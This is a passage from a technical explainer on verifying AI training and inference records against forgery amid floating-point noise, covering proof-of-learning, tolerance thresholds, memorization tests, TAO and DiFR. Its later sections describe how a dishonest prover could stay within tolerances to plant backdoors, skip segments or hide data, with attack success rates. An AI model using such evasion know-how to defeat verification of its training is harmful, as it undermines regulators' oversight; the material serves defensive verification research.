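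With the AdamW optimizer, two runs can have identical weights and still separate at the next step because their running averages of the gradient and its square differ. The equation still works if d also includes the differences in both averages and a larger matrix replaces I − ηH. With Open-1B's settings, the effect of a gradient difference on the first average halves in about seven steps, and its effect on the second halves in about fourteen.

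AdamW divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which can enlarge small differences. At the first step, this division makes the update nearly the same size for every weight, whatever the size of its gradient. If rounding makes a weight's gradient 10⁻⁶ in one run and −10⁻⁶ in the other, the two runs move that weight by almost the full learning rate in opposite directions.

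Rounding the stored weights to BF16, as Open-1B does, has a less regular effect. It usually removes a tiny difference in the update. But if the unrounded weight is close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, the two runs may round to different neighbours, and the difference then grows to between 0.4% and 0.8% of the weight.

A difference in the last bit can have a large immediate effect when a step in training chooses between separate options. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, rounding can decide which of them processes the token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists this as one cause of varying results at inference, and training uses the same kind of router in its forward pass.

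Rounding errors can also change which token a model chooses next. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traced how errors from 16-bit arithmetic build up from layer to layer until a different token becomes the most probable. That result is for inference, but in reinforcement learning the model also trains on the text it generates. Training code may also contain rules that depend on a threshold. Open-1B, for example, skips a step when the gradient is too large. If rounding put the gradient just above the limit in one run and just below it in another, only the first run would skip the step.

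### Changing a single bit

Researchers can measure this sensitivity by making one tiny change to a training run and keeping everything else the same. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount FP32 allows. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

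After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42 (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had almost closed (90.12% against 90.0%).

The models had not become the same, however. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models that differed only in which bit they changed, and any two of them gave different answers for 10.6% of the test images on average. When they varied everything that is normally random, including all the starting weights and the order of the data, the figure was 10.7%. They found much the same in several other settings:

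| Model and task | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement with all random factors varied |
|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet (a much larger image collection) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small recurrent language model, news text | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |

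The linear model fits the error equation well. It has no hidden layers and its loss has no ridges, so differences don't grow at a suitable learning rate. A one-bit change never noticeably altered the path its training took. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back, with 23.4% disagreement.

### When in training a small change matters

Kwok and colleagues studied how the effect of a small disturbance depends on when in training it happens. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, disturbed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with the same data order and deterministic operations. Without a disturbance, the two networks ended up identical, so any divergence came from the disturbance alone.

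The main measure of the result was the loss barrier. This is how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight in a 20-layer network before training it on CIFAR-10 produced a barrier, even though this disturbance was well below the level of hardware noise. The same small disturbances had much less effect when applied only 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through, only a disturbance about a tenth the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

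This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen, who found that final accuracies varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes. But Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once and measured barriers, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end and measured the spread of accuracies. An ordinary re-run also has noise at every step, so a verifier can't assume that the later part of a run will repeat closely just because a single disturbance no longer pushes the model into another valley.

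Kwok and colleagues also tested the linear theory directly and found that the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially over the whole of training and hardly depended on the size of the disturbance. In one test, they took a 50-layer network trained on a 100-class image collection and trained it further on CIFAR-10. A disturbance at the start of this second stage led to a final distance of 39.4, and one 1,000 times larger led to 40.4.

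One possible explanation is that small differences grow very fast at first and then level off, which would hide their original size. Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open. Either way, a verifier can't calculate the expected error from the linear equation alone and has to measure it.

These experiments tested language models mostly through fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT (an older text model) and OLMo-1B (about the same size as Open-1B). As in the image experiments, earlier and larger disturbances produced higher barriers. But longer pre-training sometimes made the models less stable. On two BERT tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training (2 million steps) had the highest barriers.

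Training settings also affect stability. In the image experiments, raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, as did using a wider, shallower network. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, made it less stable. The paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability, but its appendix reports the opposite. None of the combinations Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the very start of training.

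### Three distances between two models

Two runs can be far apart by one measure and close by another, so it matters which distance a verifier uses.

The distance between weights is usually measured as the length of the vector w′ − w. It responds to every change, but its size is not a reliable measure of how differently the models behave. The image models that ended 39.4 and 40.4 apart had no measurable barrier between them. In the fine-tuned language models, weight distance and barrier height had little or no correlation.

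The distance between two models' predictions is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. The difference in their average accuracy is smaller, because models can make different mistakes in equal numbers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured both for a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10. Multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 led to disagreement on 5.14% of the test images after 128 passes through the data, compared with 5.19% when the random seeds were changed entirely.

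To measure how much average accuracy varies, Jordan trained the network 60,000 times for 64 passes each, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Almost all of this variation was luck with those particular images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that true accuracy, meaning accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar images, varied by only 0.033 points. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports the same pattern in 10,000 runs of a faster training method, where the variance in true accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

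*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) takes similar measurements for inference, separately recording the first token at which two answers differ, how much the probabilities vary before that point, and the average accuracy over repeated runs.

### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan's results largely support the view that run-to-run variation is harmless for a developer deciding whether to repeat a training run in the hope of a better model. If every run is about equally good, the developer has little reason to repeat it.

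Even then, there are exceptions. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, true accuracy varied by 2.08 percentage points for the larger version, BERT-Large, and by 0.21 for the smaller one. Accuracy also varied more on data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches. Training can therefore look stable on the usual test and still produce models that perform differently on unfamiliar data.

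A verifier needs to determine whether the recorded computation produced the recorded weights, and equal accuracy is very weak evidence that it did. Thousands of different seeds give models of equal accuracy, so a prover could train with one seed and report another without changing average accuracy. A backdoor could also leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Comparing predictions is a stricter test, but it can't verify a full run, because an honest re-run with one altered bit disagrees with the original about as often as an unrelated model does.

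The weights contain the most information, but over a full run they also become too noisy to compare reliably. Jia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, or 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and batches. The reproduction error was 0.955 of the reference distance, which is how far apart two models end up when trained independently with different starting weights and batch orders. By this measure, a verifier could barely tell an honest repetition from an unrelated model.

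Turning on PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error only to 0.569. For a 50-layer network on a harder image task, it brought no reduction, probably because those settings did not cover the main source of noise. By contrast, the copies that Kwok and colleagues trained without a disturbance matched exactly. This is what one would expect from the error equation. If a verifier removes every source of noise, there is no difference to grow, but a single remaining source can still make the runs diverge.

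### How segment length sets the honest error

A verifier who can't remove the noise has to stop it from building up, and can do so by restarting each segment from a recorded checkpoint, which sets the difference d back to zero.

When Jia and colleagues re-ran their 20-layer network one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001 of the reference distance, compared with 0.955 for the full run. With a checkpoint after every pass through the data (390 steps), the error was still below 0.569, the figure for a full run with deterministic operations. Many developers already save checkpoints about that often, so they would need no extra storage.

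In segments of 12 steps, the learning rate made little difference to the error until Jia and colleagues raised it to 1, when the error increased sharply. They suggest that training becomes unstable at that rate, so tiny differences lead to distinct weights within a few steps. In the error equation, this happens because a high learning rate pushes ηh above 2 in the steeper directions.

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for checking short segments. If each step adds independent noise, the uncertainty about which path training will take grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. An exact repetition therefore becomes unlikely, but many of the paths could differ only in their last bits. The measured errors are a better guide to segment length because they show how far apart the paths are.

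A verifier also needs a scale on which to judge the error. Choi and colleagues divide it by the distance that the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the recorded run and the re-run:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

A value of 0.01 means the distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded checkpoint is 1% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. Dividing by the distance moved makes segments from different parts of a run easier to compare, because the weights move less per step when the learning rate is low.

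Shorter segments reduce the honest error, but the prover has to store more checkpoints. In the illustrative case with 1% growth per step, cutting the segment from 1,000 steps to 100 reduces the error by a factor of about 12,000. Cutting it from 100 steps to 10 reduces the error by a factor of only about 16, because over so few steps most of the error is new noise that has had little time to grow. Each cut requires ten times as many checkpoints. For Open-1B, going from one checkpoint every 100 steps to one every 10 would raise storage from about 13 terabytes to about 130.

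The best interval between checkpoints depends on how fast differences grow in the run. The prover can measure that rate by re-running a few segments of different lengths. The rate may also change during training. If large language models are as sensitive at the start as the image models were, a prover could save checkpoints more often in the first few hundred steps and less often afterwards.

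## Telling noise from forgery by comparing model weights

When a re-run differs slightly from the record, the verifier has to decide whether the difference is noise or a sign of forgery. Jia and colleagues developed a procedure for this, called proof-of-learning. They intended it for settling who owns a model after a theft and for checking the work of untrusted computers that share a training job. For both uses, it is enough if forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training, because a cheat then gains nothing.

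A regulator needs a stronger check, because a developer who wants to hide some of its training data may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for a check that no forger could pass with a feasible amount of computing power.

### Proof-of-learning step by step

During training, the prover logs the weights every k steps, the indices of the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters. The prover then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A prover with private data can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for them, because the hashes prevent the prover from substituting others.

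The verifier then works through the log:

1. Check the starting point. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) shows whether each layer's weights plausibly came from the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Measure how far the weights moved in each segment, and rank the segments within each pass through the data.
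3. Re-run the Q segments in each pass that moved the weights furthest, after checking their data against the hashes.
4. Measure the reproduction error of each re-run, which is the distance between the recorded weights and the re-run's weights. If any error exceeds the tolerance threshold, reject the record.

For each pass through the training data, the verifier repeats Q × k steps, where Q is the number of segments checked and k is the number of steps between checkpoints. In the image-classification runs of Jia and colleagues, a pass had 390 steps. If the prover saved a checkpoint every 39 steps, a verifier who checked one segment per pass would repeat a tenth of the training.

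Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes first because updates in honest training tend to be small, while a record pieced together from unrelated runs has a jump where the pieces meet. In their tests, the jump was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models. Checking the largest step in each pass always found it, whereas checking the same number of steps at random would have found it only once in 390 attempts. But a forgery might not contain a large jump, so they also suggest checking some segments at random.

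Jia and colleagues divide the error by d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models. The threshold for rejecting a segment must be above the largest error that honest training produces and below d_ref. That leaves a wide range for segments of one step, but almost none for a whole run, where the honest error nearly reached d_ref. They say the verifier should calibrate the threshold for each combination of hardware, model, dataset, learning settings and segment length.

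A tolerance also lets the prover halve the size of each checkpoint by saving FP32 weights in FP16, because the extra rounding error is far below the threshold. With hashes, this would work only if both parties' weights were identical before rounding.

### Dividing by the distance moved

The reference distance describes a whole training run, but a verifier checks segments, which may move the weights only a little. Suppose d_ref is 100 units, the threshold is 10, and a late segment moves the weights by 2 units with an honest error of 0.02. The verifier would accept any recorded endpoint within 10 units of the re-run, including one where the weights had not moved.

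The ratio of Choi and colleagues avoids this, because it divides the error by the average distance moved in the record and the re-run. If eᵢ is this ratio for segment i, the segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible when

Pr(eᵢ < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is over the hardware noise in the re-run. The threshold is ε, and δ limits how often an honest re-run may exceed it. Jia and colleagues use δ for the threshold itself. In the example, the honest segment has a ratio of about 0.01. A segment in which the recorded weights never moved has a ratio of 2 / (½(2 + 0)) = 2, the highest possible value, so the verifier can easily tell the two apart.

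Nguyen and colleagues use a similar ratio in *SciCheck* but divide only by the distance the weights moved in the verifier's re-run, so the prover's endpoint doesn't affect the divisor. A segment that the prover never computed has an error of exactly 1.

Neither ratio works well when the weights barely move. If a run stores its weights in BF16, rounding can shift a weight by the same amount however low the learning rate is. Late in training, that noise could become a large share of the movement and push honestly trained segments over the threshold.

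### False alarms and misses

A threshold test can go wrong in two ways. The verifier can reject an honest segment, which is a false alarm, or accept a forged one, which is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem over many checks. Suppose the rate is 0.1% and the verifier makes 3,000 independent checks, for example 15 in each of 200 passes through the data. The expected number of false alarms is 3,000 × 0.001 = 3, and the chance of at least one is

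1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If one failed check is enough to reject the record, the verifier will reject 19 out of 20 honest provers. To reject only one in 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 58,000 per check. Showing by experiment that a threshold is this reliable would take about 175,000 honest re-runs without a failure.

The verifier could instead tolerate a few failures. Accepting up to seven would reject only about 1% of honest provers. But a forger could then include several false segments, and one might be enough to plant a backdoor.

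Another option, suggested by Choi and colleagues, is to re-run a failed segment several times and check whether the recorded weights are a clear outlier. This guards against an unusual first re-run by the verifier, but not against an unusual original run by the prover, which every repeat will fail to match.

In practice, false alarms are not independent, because they share a calibration. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains a model by the same procedure as the prover, re-runs segments of that training, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For a small image classifier trained with non-repeatable GPU operations, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights moved, depending on the verifier's calibration run. Despite the tenfold margin, the check rejected about 3% of honest runs of this classifier. For one size of the classifier, all the false alarms from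 re-execution disappeared when the verifier trained a new model for calibration.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on a wider range of hardware, covering nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. They fine-tuned parts of existing language and image models and compared gradients instead of weights. After calibrating on the first 100 steps, they tested the next 3,000. In the worst case they rejected 13 honest steps, or 0.43%. Tripling the tolerance removed most false alarms, but a tolerance calibrated on mathematics problems still rejected 1.1% of honest segments when the training data was general instructions.

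A verifier can miss a forgery because it didn't check a false segment or because the forgery fell within the tolerance. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks n at random, the chance of picking none of the false ones is at most about (1 − s)ⁿ. With 10% false segments and ten checks, this is 35%. Nguyen and colleagues measured 31–49% in their tests, and calculate that 29 checks would catch at least 95% of such records. A prover who tampers with only one segment is much harder to catch, because ten checks would have included that segment only 1.5–12% of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' runs.

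One miss in *SciCheck* came from the tolerance instead. The verifier picked a partly false segment, in which the prover had computed only the first 35 of 50 steps. The error was 0.58, below that model's tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

### Thresholds for different stages of training

Honest error also changes during training. Su and colleagues found that honest runs differ more early on, when the loss is high, than later. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in the distance between weights and attributes it to the model converging.

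A single threshold therefore fits only part of a run. If it is high enough to pass honest early segments, it gives a forger more room than necessary in the later ones. Lowering it to suit the later segments makes honest early ones fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest using a higher threshold at the start and a lower one towards the end, but they don't consider this a complete fix because a forger who knows the rule could get round it.

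Dividing by the distance moved makes some of this adjustment automatically, as long as the error and the movement shrink together. Su and colleagues more simply keep the tolerance from the noisy first steps for the whole run, which protects honest provers but makes the check looser later on.

### Random noise and chosen deviation

Honest runs show how large the noise usually is, but not what a dishonest prover could do with a deviation of the same size, because the prover can choose the direction of the change to serve a purpose.

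The number of weights makes this difference very large. If noise moves a model with N weights a distance r in a random direction, it typically moves the model only about r/√N along any particular direction. For a model the size of Open-1B, with 1.6 billion weights, √N is about 40,000. A prover who wants to change one behaviour can move the model the full distance r in the direction that changes it, about 40,000 times as far as noise typically would. The true factor may be much smaller, because real noise grows faster in some directions than in others. But the verifier sees only the length of the deviation, which is the same in both cases.

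A prover's chosen deviations can also add up across segments. Each re-run starts from the prover's own checkpoint, which keeps floating-point noise from building up but also hides any deviation from earlier segments. If training neither shrank nor enlarged deviations, random errors from Open-1B's 810 segments would add up to about 28 times the size of one error (the square root of 810), while deviations that all pointed the same way would add up to 810 times the size of one.

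A verifier can estimate the false-alarm rate by experiment, since honest runs are easy to produce, but can estimate the miss rate only for forgeries that someone has thought to try. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Nguyen and colleagues note that published forgeries have since passed such checks with less computation than honest training requires. Srivastava and colleagues responded by removing the tolerance for small differences and having the prover log rounding decisions, so that the verifier's result matches the prover's exactly.

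### More tests on the training record

Choi and colleagues keep the tolerance but add cheaper tests that cover every segment. The main one uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well. For an example d and weights W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

If the record is genuine, M should jump for a segment's examples at the checkpoint that ends the segment. In a 124-million-weight language model, Choi and colleagues detected this jump using only 1% of each segment's data. The test caught checkpoints that no training had produced and cases where the prover had skipped even a small share of the declared data. Checking every segment this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

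They also derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the order of the data, so changing a single example gives a completely different order. This makes it hard for a forger to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The seed also fixes the starting weights. This replaces the statistical test in proof-of-learning, which they consider too loose.

The verifier uses these tests to find suspicious segments, then re-executes those segments to determine whether they were forged. Scher and Thiergart list the same combination of memorization tests and partial re-running among their methods for verifying treaties.

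The scheme is weakest against data that the prover used but did not declare, because the verifier can't test for memorization of examples it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the memorization test did not detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. They caution that both tests could miss a modest addition to only a few segments. The memorization signal also appeared weaker near the end of training, and the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

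Work from 2026 tests what else the prover could usefully record:

- Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the prover commit to the loss and the size of the update at every step, then re-run mostly the steps where these look unusual. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and altered some steps. Their ranking put 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate in the suspicious group, but only 1 of 15 steps where the trainer had skipped the update. In a timing test on a smaller model, the ranking cut the cost of an audit by 49% and 67% in two cases with false learning rates. With skipped updates, the audit cost 38% more than with plain random sampling. Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest movements probably has the same blind spot, since a skipped update does not move the weights.
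- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and occasionally repeat a step. For a language model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, so the practical version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with it.
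- Nguyen and colleagues tried to recognize forged runs from gradient statistics that the prover reports. Their best detector ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only re-execution caught these runs.

Xia and colleagues also use no tolerance. With deterministic software, they reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They therefore need their records only to choose which steps to check, and they use an exact comparison to determine whether each one is genuine.

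### Shorter segments

Shorter segments reduce the error in honest runs, which allows a tighter threshold. To measure how much this limits a dishonest prover, Su and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to 100 chosen inputs while keeping the weights within a threshold calibrated on honest runs. They repeated the test with different segment lengths, and the table shows how often they succeeded.

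| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the language model, some attempts succeeded with 2,000-step segments, but none did with one-step segments. For the image classifier, most attempts succeeded even with one-step segments, so shortening the segments is not a general solution.

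Frequent checkpoints also take a lot of storage. Su and colleagues calculate that a million-step run training only 25 million weights would need about 100 terabytes of evidence with a checkpoint at every step, compared with 50 gigabytes with one every 2,000 steps. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times the storage of their rounding logs and would still leave some error.

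*SciCheck* reduces the storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The prover commits to one pass through the data at a time, learns which segments the verifier will check, and deletes the rest. However, if the total number of checks is fixed, a prover who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the remaining training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection instead. Choi and colleagues propose asking the prover to re-run a chosen segment and save more closely spaced checkpoints, so that the verifier needs to repeat only a small part of it.

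Su and colleagues keep the long segments but change what the verifier compares. The verifier computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the recorded endpoint and once at the endpoint of the re-run. The differences between the two gradients must stay within the honest range at each of 23 percentiles. A single total distance can hide a large change to a few weights, but the upper percentiles would show it. With this check, none of the attempts to change the models' answers succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps. However, the tests covered only one method of making deliberate changes, and Su and colleagues do not claim to catch a prover who tampers directly with the optimizer's state.

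## Tolerances for single operations and outputs

A verifier can check a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which is a narrower comparison than Su and colleagues' gradient check. It recomputes the output from the inputs the prover recorded and compares the result with the prover's output.

When both parties honestly run a single operation on identical inputs, their results can differ only because of rounding inside that operation. In a segment of training, each difference also passes through later layers and steps, where it may grow. The tolerance for a single operation can therefore be far tighter. It is also easier to justify, because the verifier can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause instead of estimating it from earlier runs.

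### The largest possible error in a sum

Each basic floating-point operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where the rounding error δ is at most the unit roundoff u in magnitude. The unit roundoff is half the gap between 1 and the next representable number. It is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in FP32, 2⁻¹¹ in FP16 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.4%) in BF16.

Suppose a program adds x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from left to right, and δₖ is the rounding error when it adds xₖ. Each rounding affects everything already in the running total, so the computed sum is

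ŝ = (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)…(1 + δₙ) + x₃(1 + δ₃)…(1 + δₙ) + … + xₙ(1 + δₙ)

No term passes through more than n − 1 roundings. A product of k such factors differs from 1 by at most γₖ = ku / (1 − ku), as long as ku is below 1. The error is therefore at most

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

When nu is small, the bound is roughly nu times the sum of the terms' absolute values. It holds for any order of addition, because each term goes through at most n − 1 additions. The results from two chips that perform the sum as claimed and round to the nearest value can therefore differ by at most twice the bound.

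The rounding error bound for a sum depends on the size of its terms, not of the result. If large terms cancel, an honest prover's error can be bigger than the result, so a verifier that sets its tolerance as a fixed percentage of the result will reject honest provers.

### The typical error

The worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and in the same direction. If roundings go up and down about equally often, their errors partly cancel and the total error grows roughly as √n instead of n. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) derives bounds of this kind for the sums that make up a matrix product. These bounds replace nu with about λ√n u, where a larger λ gives more confidence that the error stays within the bound.

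One entry of an FP32 matrix product might be the sum of 4,096 products. If each product has a magnitude of about 1 and a random sign, the entry typically has a magnitude of about √4,096 = 64, while the magnitudes of the products add up to 4,096. Each product is also rounded once before the additions, so a term can go through up to n roundings instead of n − 1.

| Estimate | Calculation | Error | Share of an entry of 64 |
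|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Probabilistic bound, λ = 4 | 4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 | 0.0625 | 0.1% |
| Rough typical error | Roundings in proportion to the actual running total | 0.0001 | 0.0002% |

The typical error is much smaller than either bound because both bounds allow for a running total that climbs to 4,096. With random signs, the total usually stays below 200, so each rounding error is correspondingly smaller.

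The √n rule has exceptions. Ipsen and Zhou found that the actual error can exceed a bound based on independent roundings when long lists contain only non-negative numbers. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example in which the same rounding error repeats. A program multiplies 4,096 ones by a number that BF16 has rounded by 2⁻⁹, then adds the results. The total is off by exactly 8, whereas the tolerance assuming independent errors would be only 1.42. Tensor cores can also cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which biases sums towards zero. Shi found this bias on both GPUs tested and used a worst-case bound for it.

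Shi's program calculates a separate tolerance for every number in an operation's output, based on the inputs. λ has to rise only to about 7.7 to cover a million numbers with a one-in-a-million chance of any false alarm. The tests covered 13 operations from language-model software, including some from the backward pass of training. In 33,960 honest runs on each of two GPUs, the program raised no false alarms. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. For the gradient of one normalization operation, the smallest fixed tolerance that would pass all honest runs varied by a factor of 20 between kinds of input.

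### TAO: calculated and measured tolerances

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025 as *NAO*, presents a verification system based on tolerances for single operations. The system splits a model into its PyTorch operations (between 1,000 and 5,000 in the models tested) and gives each operation two acceptance regions, which are ranges of outputs that the verifier accepts.

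One region comes from rounding-error bounds like those above. Yao and colleagues calculate a bound for each operation separately, because a bound carried through a deep network would become too loose to use. They prefer the probabilistic version with λ = 4, which they say holds with at least 99.93% confidence.

The other region comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU, and compared every operation's output between each pair of GPUs. They sorted the differences by size and recorded percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. The threshold at each percentile is the largest value seen for any input and pair of GPUs, multiplied by three. A prover's errors must stay below the threshold at every percentile, so it can't make every number in the output as wrong as the largest error from honest computation.

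For the two language models tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds. When the prover and challenger disagree, the system narrows the dispute to one operation. That operation's output fails if it is outside the calculated bound. If it is within the bound, reviewers can re-run the operation and vote using the measured thresholds, but this requires most of the reviewers to be honest.

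Yao and colleagues tested the system by simulating a dishonest prover who knows all the rules and wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer. The attack makes small changes to the outputs of operations throughout the network, adjusts them to favour the wrong answer, and trims any change that leaves the acceptance region. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with ranges covering five groups of wrong answers, from those the model originally gave a fairly high probability to those it gave the lowest.

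| Model | Worst-case bounds | Probabilistic bounds | Measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A mathematically guaranteed bound can be loose enough to let a forger choose the model's answer. With the measured thresholds, failed attacks closed at most about 12% of the gap between the model's answer and the wrong one. The system raised no disputes in honest runs on 1,000 inputs.

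All these results are for inference in FP32, whereas much of training uses BF16, whose unit roundoff is 65,536 times larger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested attacks on the numbers passed between layers during inference in both formats. In BF16, the changes an attacker needed were about as small as honest errors, so hardly any threshold could separate the two. In FP32, honest errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest successful attack.

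Yao and colleagues propose extending TAO to training by finding first the earliest disputed step and then the disputed operation within it, but did not test this. The extension would need thresholds for the backward pass and the optimizer. It might also need new measurements during the run, because inference uses fixed weights but training changes them at every step. In mixture-of-experts models, both parties would need a rule for near-ties so that a permitted difference doesn't send a token to another expert, and Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on it in advance.

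### Checking the output of inference

Other methods compare the model's outputs rather than its individual operations. They show how much evidence a verifier needs to distinguish rounding noise from a real change.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the randomness in text generation. A language model gives each possible next token a score ℓ, and a common sampling method adds random noise g, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

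zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the verifier knows the random seed, it can reproduce the noise, so only differences in ℓ can lead it to a different token. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and, for each token, subtracts the z of the provider's choice from the z of its own top choice. The two choices are usually the same, which gives a score of zero. Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR and average the scores over many tokens.

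The tests of Token-DiFR used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They measured performance by AUC, which is how well a score separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC covered only false-alarm rates below 1%. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's memory of earlier text in FP8, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

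The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still check whether the text is about as probable as it should be, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its text was as probable, on average, as the honest model's. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression.

The method became less sensitive when it had to accept a wider range of honest setups. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different GPUs, and the standard score could no longer detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, though it could when verifier and provider used the same hardware and software. One honest program differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of the main comparison for this model. A verifier of training must also choose which setups to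 accept, and each extra type of chip increases the noise that can hide a forgery.

#### Comparing the numbers inside the model

Comparing output tokens gives little information when most of them match, so Activation-DiFR compares activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The provider multiplies a token's thousands of activations by a random matrix and sends the result, a fingerprint of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, so the verifier can compare fingerprints instead of full activations. This method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

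*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) encodes the 128 largest activations from the last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. It uses the largest because small activations often result from cancellation and so vary more between runs. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents matched in 99.5% of cases for the 128 largest activations and 91.5% for all 4,096.

The verifier counts mismatched exponents and, where the exponents match, compares the mantissas. In tests across two types of GPU and three attention programs, TOPLOC accepted every honest run. It rejected every run with a different model or a secretly altered prompt, such as one instructing the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. The margin for detecting FP8 was small, however, and Ong and colleagues say reliable detection may require matching hardware and software.

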